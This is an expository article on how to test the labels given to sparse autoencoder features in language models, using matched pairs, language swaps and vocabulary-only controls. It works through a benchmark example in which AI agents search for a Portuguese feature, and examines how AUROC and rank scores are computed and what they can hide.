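# Testing what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to: matched pairs, language swaps and vocabulary-only controls

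## What is claimed when a feature is said to respond to something?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can inspect. Most features have a short label, such as "Portuguese" or "errors in code", which is a claim about which texts activate the feature. Researchers test such claims with contrastive probes, which are sets of texts in which the property named in the label varies separately from the words, topics and formats that usually accompany it.

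A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. The network's individual units, called neurons, seldom have one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons.

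An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Write $x$ for the model's vector at one token. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of the feature at that token, and the feature "fires" there if the number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

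$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed vector, and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Because $x$ also carries information about earlier tokens, a feature can fire on a word in one sentence but not in another. Without this information, features could respond only to single words.

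Only a few features fire at once because training penalises activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) minimised the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty that grows with every activation, so a feature stays at zero unless it reduces the squared distance by more than it adds to the penalty. Their SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE. Some newer SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

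The direction $d_i$ can also be used for steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple $\alpha$ of $d_i$ to the model's internal vector $h$ and observes how the output changes. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, write this as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_i$. Steering is evidence about how a feature affects the output, not about what makes it fire.

### From top-activating texts to a label

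Training does not assign meanings to an SAE's features, so researchers infer them afterwards by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which a feature is most active, and looking for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical range for a dictionary, which is too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore usually rely on auto-interpretation, in which a language model receives the top-activating texts and writes the label. Some set-ups give the model a wider range of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that supplies up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A second language model then receives the label and an excerpt, and predicts whether the feature fires.

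Suppose, to take an invented example, that a feature's top-activating texts all look like these:

- "We are sorry for the delay to your order."
- "Sorry about the wrong invoice. A new one is on its way."
- "We are so sorry that your parcel arrived damaged."

"Apologies" would be a natural label. But every one of the texts also contains the word "sorry", and every one comes from a message to a customer. Leaving the customers aside, at least four descriptions fit the evidence perfectly. They part ways only on other texts:

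| Description of the feature | Apology with "sorry" | Apology without "sorry" | "Sorry" without an apology | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| The word "sorry" | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Apologies that use the word "sorry" | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Apologies, and any other use of "sorry" | fires | fires | fires | silent |

All the top-activating texts are apologies containing "sorry", which fit all four descriptions, so more of them would not show which description is right. Random texts help little, because nearly all of them contain neither an apology nor the word. A label can therefore predict activations very well on a mixture of top and random texts and still describe the wrong property. Telling the descriptions apart requires sentences like "I should have called you, and I ask your forgiveness" (an apology without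 "sorry") and "The garden was in a sorry state" ("sorry" without an apology). The second is a hard negative, a text that lacks the property but is easy to confuse with texts that have it. The set-up in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* goes some way towards providing such texts. It includes 50 random texts on which the feature does not fire, and up to 50 others on which it does not fire but a feature with a similar direction does.

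Mistakes of this kind are common enough that Kim and colleagues gave them their own categories when they built a tool for checking labels. One category covers explanations that omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word fragment, and another covers explanations that omit a shared topic, domain or tone. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out the converse problem, that a description may be adequate for one feature but fit many others equally well, so it does not identify the feature it was written for.

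A feature's label is best read as a hypothesis. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They rate the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, moderate if it includes correct predictions on unseen texts both with and without the property, and stronger if it includes tests with hard negatives and counterexamples.

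### Two halves of the claim

Someone who labels a feature "apologies" predicts that it fires only on apologies (specificity) and that it fires on every apology (sensitivity). A feature can have either property without the other. For example, a feature that fires only on apologies containing the word "sorry" has perfect specificity but misses every apology worded differently.

Bricken and colleagues define specificity slightly differently: when the feature is on, the context is usually present. Whether a feature meets this definition depends partly on how rare the context is. If texts without the context are far more common than texts with it, a feature that rarely fires on them can still have a fair share of its firings there. The two definitions also require different samples. Testing this one means taking texts where the feature fired and counting how many contain the context. Testing the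 other means taking texts known to lack the context and measuring how often the feature fires.

Top-activating texts provide no evidence about a feature's sensitivity. They are selected because the feature fired on them, so the sample cannot include any misses.

The basic way to test either half of the claim is to compare a matched pair of texts that differ, as far as the author can control, only in the thing being tested. Three controls apply this design to different surface cues.

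- A topic-preserving control keeps the subject and drops the property, as in a message that reports a late parcel without apologising for it. It tests specificity.
- A vocabulary-only control supplies the typical words without the property, either as a bare list or, in a harder form, inserted into unrelated running text. It also tests specificity.
- A language swap puts the same content into another language or script, so that the familiar words disappear and the meaning remains. It tests sensitivity.

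The last assignment holds for labels that name content. Karne (2026) explains in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* that such a label implies the feature will respond to that content however someone writes it. This prediction often failed when Karne tested it in Serbian. If the label names a language, as "Portuguese" does, translation removes the named property, so the same swap tests specificity instead.

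### Forerunners

Researchers were testing for shortcuts separately before SAEs. In the late 2010s, many studied language models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict, for example, a word's part of speech from the model's internal vector. High accuracy might mean that the vectors encoded grammar, or that the probe had learned the task itself from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

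With vectors from the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real parts of speech (97.2%) but reached only 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so accuracy and selectivity ranked the two layers in opposite orders.

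*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. It argued that a pure memoriser is therefore the best possible solver, and that the task hardly resembles language. Researchers kept the idea of a control but fit it to whichever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was the position of an internal state within a chain of reasoning. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still scored above it.

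SAE features do not carry the same risk of memorising, because nobody trains them on the property that their label later names. The risk with features is misreading the texts that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can happen in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed the language model BERT sentences from several text collections and looked at which sentences activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. In those from a collection of novels, characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Any one of these sets, read alone, would have supported a confident label.

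Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, against 4 of 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But both annotators also saw a pattern for 27 of 33 directions drawn at random in BERT's vector space, so coherent top texts are poor evidence that a direction has any special meaning. This is partly because sentences close together in the space resemble one another, which makes the texts at the extreme end of almost any direction look coherent. These are small samples from one model's neurons, and SAEs exist partly to find better units than neurons, but the procedure of reading top texts is the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on several datasets, which exposes patterns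 peculiar to one dataset but would not expose a cue that accompanies the property in all of them.

When Bricken and colleagues introduced their SAE features, they tried to check specificity by calculation, using contexts that a program can recognise, such as Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired, so the feature was roughly 3,300 times as likely to fire on a token in Arabic script as on any other token. The share of Arabic script rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. The feature also fired on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so "Arabic script" is a better label than "Arabic". Its sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script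 feature fired in exactly those places.

Few properties can be identified from a text's script alone. For features such as "brain sciences", Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating passages per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Passages with strong activations matched the labels closely, and those with weaker activations matched less well. They reported that sensitivity was harder to quantify because it is difficult to produce texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they tested a Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence.

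The same paper includes a small contrastive test done by hand. One feature fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It might have been detecting typing errors, so the researchers put "rihgt" into ordinary English prose, where the feature did not fire. They also tried a division by zero, which contains no misspelling, and the feature fired. The test therefore covered the cue (a misspelling) without the property (an error in code) and the property without the cue, though only in a handful of examples.

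Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity by giving a language model 15 activating passages per feature, having it write ten similar ones, and counting how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 for predicting activations, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Blinded human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. A feature with a high-scoring label can therefore fail to fire on most of what the label describes. A high sensitivity score is harder to interpret, because texts written to resemble the activating passages are likely to repeat their vocabulary and format as well as their meaning.

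## What do the controls look like on one feature, and how is the result scored?

Tan and colleagues released SAEScientist-Bench in September 2026. It is a benchmark of 20 tasks in which an AI agent searches an SAE's dictionary for the feature that best matches a given concept. For the task on Portuguese, Tan and colleagues print the full test texts and the activations of the competing features, so a reader can follow the test from the sentences to the final score.

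The language model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, and the SAE comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. For the Portuguese task, the agent searches the 131,072 features at layer 9. It can send up to 64 of its own texts at a time, either to find which features are most active on them or to measure how active particular features are. At the end it submits one feature.

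Tan and colleagues then test that feature on 20 evaluation texts the agent has never seen. Eight are Portuguese sentences, and eight are hard negatives, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. The other four are neutral controls, which are English sentences on unrelated subjects. They also test the same texts on a reference feature, number 41424, which they chose using Neuronpedia, a public website that documents SAE features. A separate part of the benchmark measures steering.

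### Six texts, three features

The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first requested the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. None of the eight lists included 49607, the feature Sol eventually submitted. Sol found it only after extending the lists to 500 features, and reported that it then appeared for nine of twelve Portuguese texts. In its ninth request, Sol measured 49607, another candidate (68458) and the reference feature on six contrasting texts. Sol did not know that the third feature was the reference.

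| Text | What it keeps or changes | 41424 (reference) | 68458 | 49607 (Sol's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about a Sunday morning | has the property | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | has the property, new topic | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about the Portuguese language | topic without the language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | same content, related language | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
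| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | same content, very close language | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
| List of 13 Portuguese words from the Sunday passage | vocabulary without sentences | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

A feature for Portuguese should fire on the first two texts. Feature 68458 is very active on the Sunday passage but inactive on the restaurant request, which rules out "Portuguese" as its label. It is also active on the Galician translation and, more weakly, on the Spanish one, so it may respond to something in the content of the passage. The passage's main words alone don't activate it, because it is inactive on the word list that contains them.

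The English text discusses Portuguese but is not written in it. If feature 49607 responded to any discussion of Portuguese, it should have fired here, but it did not. The reference feature, 41424, fired at 33.67, higher than on either Portuguese text. The English text and the Sunday passage are both 25 words long, so length does not explain this. Feature 41424 therefore does not respond only to text in Portuguese.

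The Spanish translation keeps the content but changes the language to a related one. Neither 41424 nor 49607 activates on it, so neither responds simply to Sunday mornings and coffee, or to Romance languages in general. Galician is a harder control because it is the closest relative of Portuguese and shares much of its spelling. On the Galician translation, 49607 activates at 60% of its level on the Portuguese original, and 41424 at 41% (author's calculation). Sol's feature may therefore respond partly to word forms that the two languages share.

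The reference feature is slightly more active on the word list than on the passage the words came from, so sentences are not required to activate it. The activation of Sol's feature drops only from 7.04 to 5.04. How much this matters depends on the exact label, since a list of Portuguese words is in one sense still Portuguese. Tan and colleagues define the concept in their steering test as coherent, grammatical Portuguese and do not accept isolated words. Under that definition, the list is a vocabulary-only control, and both features respond to it strongly.

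### Adding words to a sentence

In its last request, Sol tested whether feature 49607 responds to isolated words or to connected language. It lengthened a thank-you step by step and added two texts that contain Portuguese words but no Portuguese sentence. The dictionary rank in the last column is the feature's place among all 131,072 features sorted by activation on that text, with 1 the most active.

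| Text | Words | Activation of 49607 | Dictionary rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obrigado." (Thank you.) | 1 | 1.01 | 3,506 |
| "Obrigado pela ajuda." (… for the help.) | 3 | 1.77 | 1,232 |
| … "que você ofereceu" (… that you offered) | 6 | 5.49 | 188 |
| … "ontem durante a reunião" (… yesterday during the meeting) | 10 | 6.05 | 211 |
| … and a clause about finishing a project on time | 22 | 8.48 | 198 |
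| List of Portuguese words, including "obrigado" and "saudade" | 8 | 2.58 | 1,273 |
| English sentence that quotes four Portuguese words | 15 | 2.63 | 5,685 |

The rise from 1.01 to 8.48, compared with 2.58 for the list, may be evidence that the feature responds to connected Portuguese, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the extensions change both content and length. The longest thank-you has 22 words, and the list has eight.

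Part of the rise also comes from the method itself. The benchmark scores a text by the mean of its three highest activations. Gemma computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so adding words to the end of a text cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. Each extension adds tokens that might enter the top three and removes only the final full stop, so the score could hardly have fallen.

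The scores do not show that 49607 reliably separates sentences from lists. Among texts of similar length, the six-word thank-you scores 5.49, more than twice the eight-word list's 2.58, but the 13-word list from the ninth request scores 5.04, higher than the 4.71 for a 12-word sentence about wind and waves in Sol's last request. The three-word sentence "O vento aumentou" (The wind picked up) scores 2.58, the same as the eight-word list.

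A better test would hold the words and the length fixed, for instance by randomly shuffling the 22 words of the longest thank-you. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of ways to turn token vectors into one vector per passage, limits the difference in length between the two passages of a matched pair to 25 tokens, so that length can't act as a cue.

Another safeguard is to identify which features vary with text length and check whether the candidate is one of them. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies such features by comparing the longest tenth of human-written texts in each subject area with the shortest tenth and listing the ten features whose average values differ most. A feature counts as sensitive to length only if it appears on every area's list. This rule excludes features that merely respond to the subject of one area's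 long texts.

### One number per text

A comparison of texts needs one number per text, and the rule for combining the token activations can change the result. Tan and colleagues take the mean of the three largest activations, leaving out the special tokens that mark the structure of the input. If $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)}$ are those three activations, the text-level activation is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(f_{(1)} + f_{(2)} + f_{(3)}\right)$$

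The obvious alternative to the top-three mean is the maximum, $f_{(1)}$, but the two can rank texts differently, as two of the evaluation texts for feature 49607 show. On the Portuguese sentence "Guarde uma cópia do documento em um lugar seguro" (Keep a copy of the document in a safe place), the feature fires on three tokens, with a peak of 2.96 and a top-three mean of 2.60. On a hard negative, the English sentence "Lisboa, fado, obrigado, pastel appeared on the vocabulary sheet", it fires on only one token, at 5.56, so the top-three mean includes two zeros and is 1.85. The English sentence therefore scores higher than the Portuguese one by the maximum but lower by the top-three mean.

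Over all the evaluation texts, switching from the maximum to the top-three mean raises the feature's AUROC from 0.969 to 1.000. AUROC is the share of positive–control pairs in which the positive text scores higher. There are 96 pairs, so 0.969 means that the control scored higher in three of them with the maximum (author's calculation). All three involve the vocabulary sentence, because it is the only control on which 49607 fires.

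Tan and colleagues regard the spike as an artefact that averaging should remove. That is reasonable if the property is a language, which should show on many tokens of a sentence. But the rule divides any one-token response by three, so it is suitable only for properties that extend over several tokens. A feature for spelling mistakes would be at a disadvantage, because a text may contain only one mistake. The rule also does little to lower a control's score when the feature fires on three or more of its Portuguese words, as the 5.04 for Sol's longer word list shows.

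Karne compared three pooling rules on SAE features of Gemma-3-27B and chose the activation at the last token. The maximum stayed close to its ceiling of 1.0 throughout, the mean over all tokens varied erratically between layers, and only the last token cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also compares pooling rules, and it compares graded activations with a binary record of whether a feature fired.

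Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for using only the last token, but its lead was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. Agarwal pooled the models' own vectors and trained a classifier on them, so these figures do not apply directly to single SAE features. They do show that a difference of a few hundredths between two published AUROCs may come from the pooling rule alone.

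### Counting pairs

In the calculation of AUROC, a tied pair counts as half a win. With $W$ pairs won, $T$ pairs tied, $n_P$ positives and $n_C$ controls,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_P\, n_C}$$

The result is 1 if every positive scores above every control, about 0.5 if the scores have nothing to do with the property, and 0 if the order is completely reversed. It requires no threshold. Tan and colleagues convert it into an "Activation" score out of 100:

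$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 or lower becomes a score of zero, so a feature that consistently activates more strongly on the controls gets the same score as one that does not distinguish the texts.

One example is feature 114418, which the Anthropic model Claude Opus 5 submitted for Portuguese. Its activations on the eight positives are 9.9, 9.5, 9.1, 8.7, 7.2, 1.1, 0.0 and 0.0. On the twelve controls they are 2.6, 2.6, 2.1, 1.6, 1.3, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.0 and 0.0. The author calculated the count that follows.

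| Positive texts | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Five texts, 7.2 to 9.9 | 60 | 60 (above every control) |
| One text, 1.1 | 12 | 6 (above five controls, and above a sixth before rounding) |
| Two texts, 0.0 | 24 | 2 (four ties at half a point each) |
| Total | 96 | 68 |

The AUROC is 68/96, or 0.708, and the Activation score is 41.7, which matches the published figure. The rounded values alone would give an AUROC of 67.5/96, because one positive and one control are tied at 1.1. The published score implies that the positive was slightly higher before rounding.

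This feature clearly separates five of the eight sentences, barely responds to a sixth and misses two altogether. A feature that activates slightly more on Portuguese in general could have the same AUROC of 0.708, so a report needs to give the miss rate, here two out of eight, along with the AUROC to show the difference.

Pooling the controls can also hide which kind a feature fails on. Feature 114418 has an AUROC of 0.734 against the hard negatives but only 0.656 against the neutral controls (author's calculation). It fires on all four unrelated English sentences, including one about measuring flour, so confusion between Portuguese and things associated with Portugal is not its main problem.

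The more common danger is that many easy controls outweigh a few hard ones. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested methods for detecting concepts on 36 positives, 36 random negatives and only two to eight hard negatives per concept. For the concept of JSON, a data format, a hard negative might be code that handles data without mentioning JSON. A detector that ranked every positive above every random negative but did no better than chance on the hard ones would still get a pooled AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97 (author's calculation). The paper also compares its method with a rival on hard negatives alone, which removes this effect.

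### Dictionary rank

AUROC compares a feature's activation on one text with its activation on another. Dictionary rank compares the feature with all the other features on the same text. Tan and colleagues use it because a feature could separate the texts perfectly and still make up a very small part of the model's activity on Portuguese. A feature that does not fire receives the worst possible rank, 131,072. They average the ranks over the eight positives, giving $r_f$ for the submitted feature and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference feature, and calculate

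$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\mathrm{ref}}}{r_f + r_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The reference feature has a mean rank of 13 on the Portuguese sentences, and Sol's has a mean rank of 642.625. Sol's Rank score is therefore 3.97, although both features have an AUROC of 1.000. The ranks also explain why feature 49607 was missing from Sol's first lists, which stopped at 80 features.

Rank adds to raw activation by showing how strongly a feature fires relative to others on the same text. Between the six-word and 22-word thank-yous, the activation of feature 49607 rises from 5.49 to 8.48, but its rank slips slightly from 188 to 198. Other features rise too, as one would expect if longer texts give every feature more tokens to fire on. The feature's activation is nearly the same on the eight-word list (2.58) and the English sentence with quoted words (2.63), but its rank is 1,273 on the list and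 5,685 on the sentence, because far more features are strongly active on the sentence.

Because the Rank score uses the mean of the ranks, one missed text can lower it sharply. If a feature ranks first on seven of the eight Portuguese sentences but does not fire on the other, its mean rank is about 16,385 and its score is 0.16. If it does not fire on two, its score cannot exceed 0.08, which is the score feature 114418 received. Using the median rank, or the mean over the texts on which the feature fires together with a separate miss rate, would distinguish weak responses from missing ones.

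A high rank on Portuguese text is not evidence that a feature is specific to Portuguese, because a feature that is active on nearly everything will rank high there too. Kimi K3, an agent from Moonshot AI, rejected feature 19127 because it reached 35.33 on an English passage about a visit to a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation. The same feature ranked first on a sentence about a sleeping cat in another task that uses the layer-9 dictionary.

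The next table shows the results for five features on the 20 evaluation texts. The Rank scores for features 41424, 49607, 27283 and 114418, and the AUROCs for the first three, come from Tan and colleagues. The author calculated the other entries from their activations. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, chose feature 27283.

| Feature | Lowest positive | Highest control | Silent positives | Controls on which it fires | AUROC | Rank score |
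|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (reference) | 14.4 | 13.0 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 49607 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 1.000 | 3.97 |
| 27283 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 0.958 | 30.8 |
| 68458 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 0.729 | at most 0.16 |
| 114418 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 0.708 | 0.08 |

### What a perfect score can hide

The reference feature has an AUROC of 1.000, but the gap between its positives and controls is narrow. The lowest-scoring positive, a Portuguese sentence about batteries, scores 14.4. The highest-scoring control, the English sentence "Uma is a Portuguese article, and não expresses negation", scores 13.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the gap were 14 instead of 1.4.

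The feature also fires on seven of the twelve controls. If the test recorded only whether it fired, its AUROC would fall from 1.000 to 0.708, while that of Sol's feature would fall only to 0.958 (author's calculation). Across the benchmark, reference features fire on average on 61% of the hard negatives, yet their AUROC against hard negatives is 0.992. This feature's AUROC of 1.000 therefore supports the claim that it is more active on these Portuguese sentences than on these controls, but not the stronger claim that it "fires only on Portuguese".

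Adding a single control text can change the result. Sol's English text about Portuguese scores 33.67, higher than all eight of the reference feature's positives. Including it as a thirteenth control would lower the AUROC to 96/104, or 0.923. Sol's word list scores 23.08, higher than seven of the eight positives, and including both texts would lower the AUROC to 97/112, or 0.866. These AUROCs are the author's calculations, and they compare texts of different lengths, since the evaluation positives have between 7 and 13 words and the English text has 25. But the feature also scored lower on Sol's Portuguese passage than on the English text, and both have 25 words.

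Another agent's controls suggest what the evaluation texts missed. Claude Opus 4.8 tested the reference feature on a French text saying that Brazil is the largest country in South America and naming its capital. The feature's activation was 45.58 on that text and 10.02 on a Portuguese passage about a neighbour's new car. Kimi K3 tested an English text about Portugal's beaches, wine and cities, and the feature did not activate.

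Sol's English text and the French text both mention Brazil, and Kimi's text does not, so feature 41424 may respond to Brazil as well as to Portuguese. The word "Portuguese" cannot explain the French result, because the French text does not contain it in any form. Three texts are too few to be sure, but the benchmark's score could not have revealed this problem, because none of the twelve evaluation controls mentions Brazil. An English text about Brazilian football or rivers that does not refer to the language would be an easy test.

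For Sol's feature, 49607, the 13-word list scores higher than four of the eight evaluation positives. Adding the list as a control would reduce the AUROC to 100/104, or 0.962 (author's calculation). This fault is smaller than the reference feature's and different in kind. The controls show that the reference feature, 41424, responds to a topic, while 49607 may respond to Portuguese words alone.

### Chance and reused test texts

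With over a hundred thousand features to choose from, some will pass a small test by luck. Suppose that a feature has nothing to do with Portuguese and puts the 20 evaluation texts in random order. There are

$$\binom{20}{8} = 125{,}970$$

ways to distribute the eight positives over the 20 places, and only one of them puts all eight at the top. A random ordering therefore reaches an AUROC of 1.000 once in 125,970 times. If all 131,072 features ordered the texts at random, about one of them (1.04 on average) would separate positives from controls perfectly, and the probability of at least one such feature would be about 65%. A slightly lower standard lets in many more. Twelve orderings lose no more than four pairs, so about 12 features would reach the 0.958 of feature 27283 by luck. All these figures are the author's calculations.

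The calculation assumes no ties and independent random orderings. Real features are inactive on most texts, which produces many ties, and a feature can score 1.000 only if it fires on all eight positives, so chance alone should produce fewer perfect scores than the calculation suggests. Real features also don't order texts at random. The eight Portuguese sentences share accents, common short words and word endings, and a feature that responds to one of these may separate the texts without responding to Portuguese as such.

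Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes the same problem for researchers who search 32,000 features for ones that correlate with positive or negative sentiment. He proposes giving each feature an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the sentiment labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels better than its knockoff by a sufficient margin.

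Of the 512 most active features of a small model, 129 passed when tested on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The target was no more than 10% false discoveries on average. The guarantee of meeting that target assumes the activations are normally distributed, which is doubtful because they are mostly zero. The method also needs more texts than features, so it could not work with 20 texts. A feature that fails may still carry some signal, although Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlation.

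Whether luck is a concern in SAEScientist-Bench depends on who chose the feature. Sol selected feature 49607 using its own texts and had no access to the evaluation texts, so those texts were a real test of the feature. A random ordering would pass that test once in 125,970 times. Tan and colleagues took a few reference features directly from Neuronpedia's public presets. For the rest, they retrieved candidates with six positive and six negative texts, then checked them on the same 20 texts that later produced the scores. They argue that the reference features are a fixed standard and not specially tuned competitors. The benchmark does use them that way, but a score on texts that helped to choose a feature is still likely to be too high. The reference features' mean Activation score of 98.92, against 92.91 for the best agent, includes this advantage.

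Luck alone is still a poor explanation for feature 41424's result. A random ordering separates six positives from six negatives once in 924 times, so about 142 features would pass a first stage that required perfect separation by chance. The probability that any of those 142 would also separate the 20 evaluation texts is about one in 900 (author's calculation). A more serious problem with reusing the texts is that selection favours features whose faults those texts do not reveal, such as a possible response to Brazil.

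The remedy is to use fresh texts for the final test. AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts taken from SAE labels, has such a rule. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it by picking the best detector for a concept on that concept's training texts and reporting the AUROC on separate test texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains the SAE on 60% of its data, uses another 20% to assign a concept to each feature, and reserves the last 20% for testing what the features do.

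Using more texts also makes perfect separation by chance less likely. With 16 positives and 24 controls, the expected number of perfect separations among 131,072 random orderings falls from about 1 to about 0.000002 (author's calculation).

The agents' own texts are nearly a fresh test of the reference feature, because Tan and colleagues did not use them to choose it. They report its activation on four Portuguese passages by Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and on nine controls, including translations, word lists and texts about Portugal or Brazil. Pairing each passage with each control gives 36 pairs, and the feature activates more strongly on the Portuguese passage in 26 of them, for an AUROC of 0.722 (author's calculation). This score does not estimate the feature's usual performance, because the agents wrote many of the controls to expose faults and the paper prints selected examples.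 However, the score fell from 1.000 because these controls were of new kinds. Another dozen English sentences about Lisbon, pastries and grammar would also have been a fresh test, but would probably have left the score at 1.000.

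## How are matched pairs built so that only one thing differs?

The faults of the Portuguese features became apparent only when agents tried new kinds of control. The usual way to find such controls systematically is to list whatever tends to accompany the property, then write texts that separate each of these things from it.

### From a list of cues to a set of texts

The tester must first define the property precisely enough that two readers would sort the same texts the same way. For "apologies", the tester must decide whether "I am sorry for your loss" counts. If the label covers only texts in which a writer admits a fault to the person affected, condolences become controls.

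The next step is to list the surface cues that the top-activating texts share: words, strings, topics, formats, sentence frames and lengths. Tan and colleagues' criteria for judging steered output contain similar lists. The criterion for weather forecasts excludes climate analysis, past storm damage and a radar display without a prediction, and the one for job advertisements excludes career advice, hiring trends and layoffs. Each of these exclusions could become a control text.

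For each cue, the tester then writes one text that keeps the cue but drops the property, and another that keeps the property but drops the cue. The table shows an invented example for a feature whose top texts resemble "I am sorry that your parcel arrived late."

| Suspected cue | Cue without an apology | Apology without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The word "sorry" | "Your parcel arrived in a sorry condition." | "Please forgive me for sending your parcel late." |
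| Topic: deliveries | "Your parcel will arrive on Friday, not Wednesday." | "I am sorry that I shouted at your brother." |
| Format: letter to a customer | "Dear Ms Hall, I enclose your new card. Kind regards, Tom" | "sorry im late, the bus broke down" |
| Frame: "I am … that …" | "I am told that your parcel arrived late." | "Sorry about the late parcel." |
| Polite tone | "Would you kindly sign for the parcel?" | "Yeah, I broke your mug. Sorry." |

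A feature for apologies should fire on every text in the right-hand column and on none in the middle column. If it responds to one of the cues instead, we can identify that cue from the pattern of errors.

"I am told that your parcel arrived late" differs from the original apology by a single word. It is the closest match in the table, but comparing the two sentences can't show whether a feature responds to apologies or to the word "sorry", because the change removes both. A close match helps only if it changes either the property or the suspected cue without changing the other.

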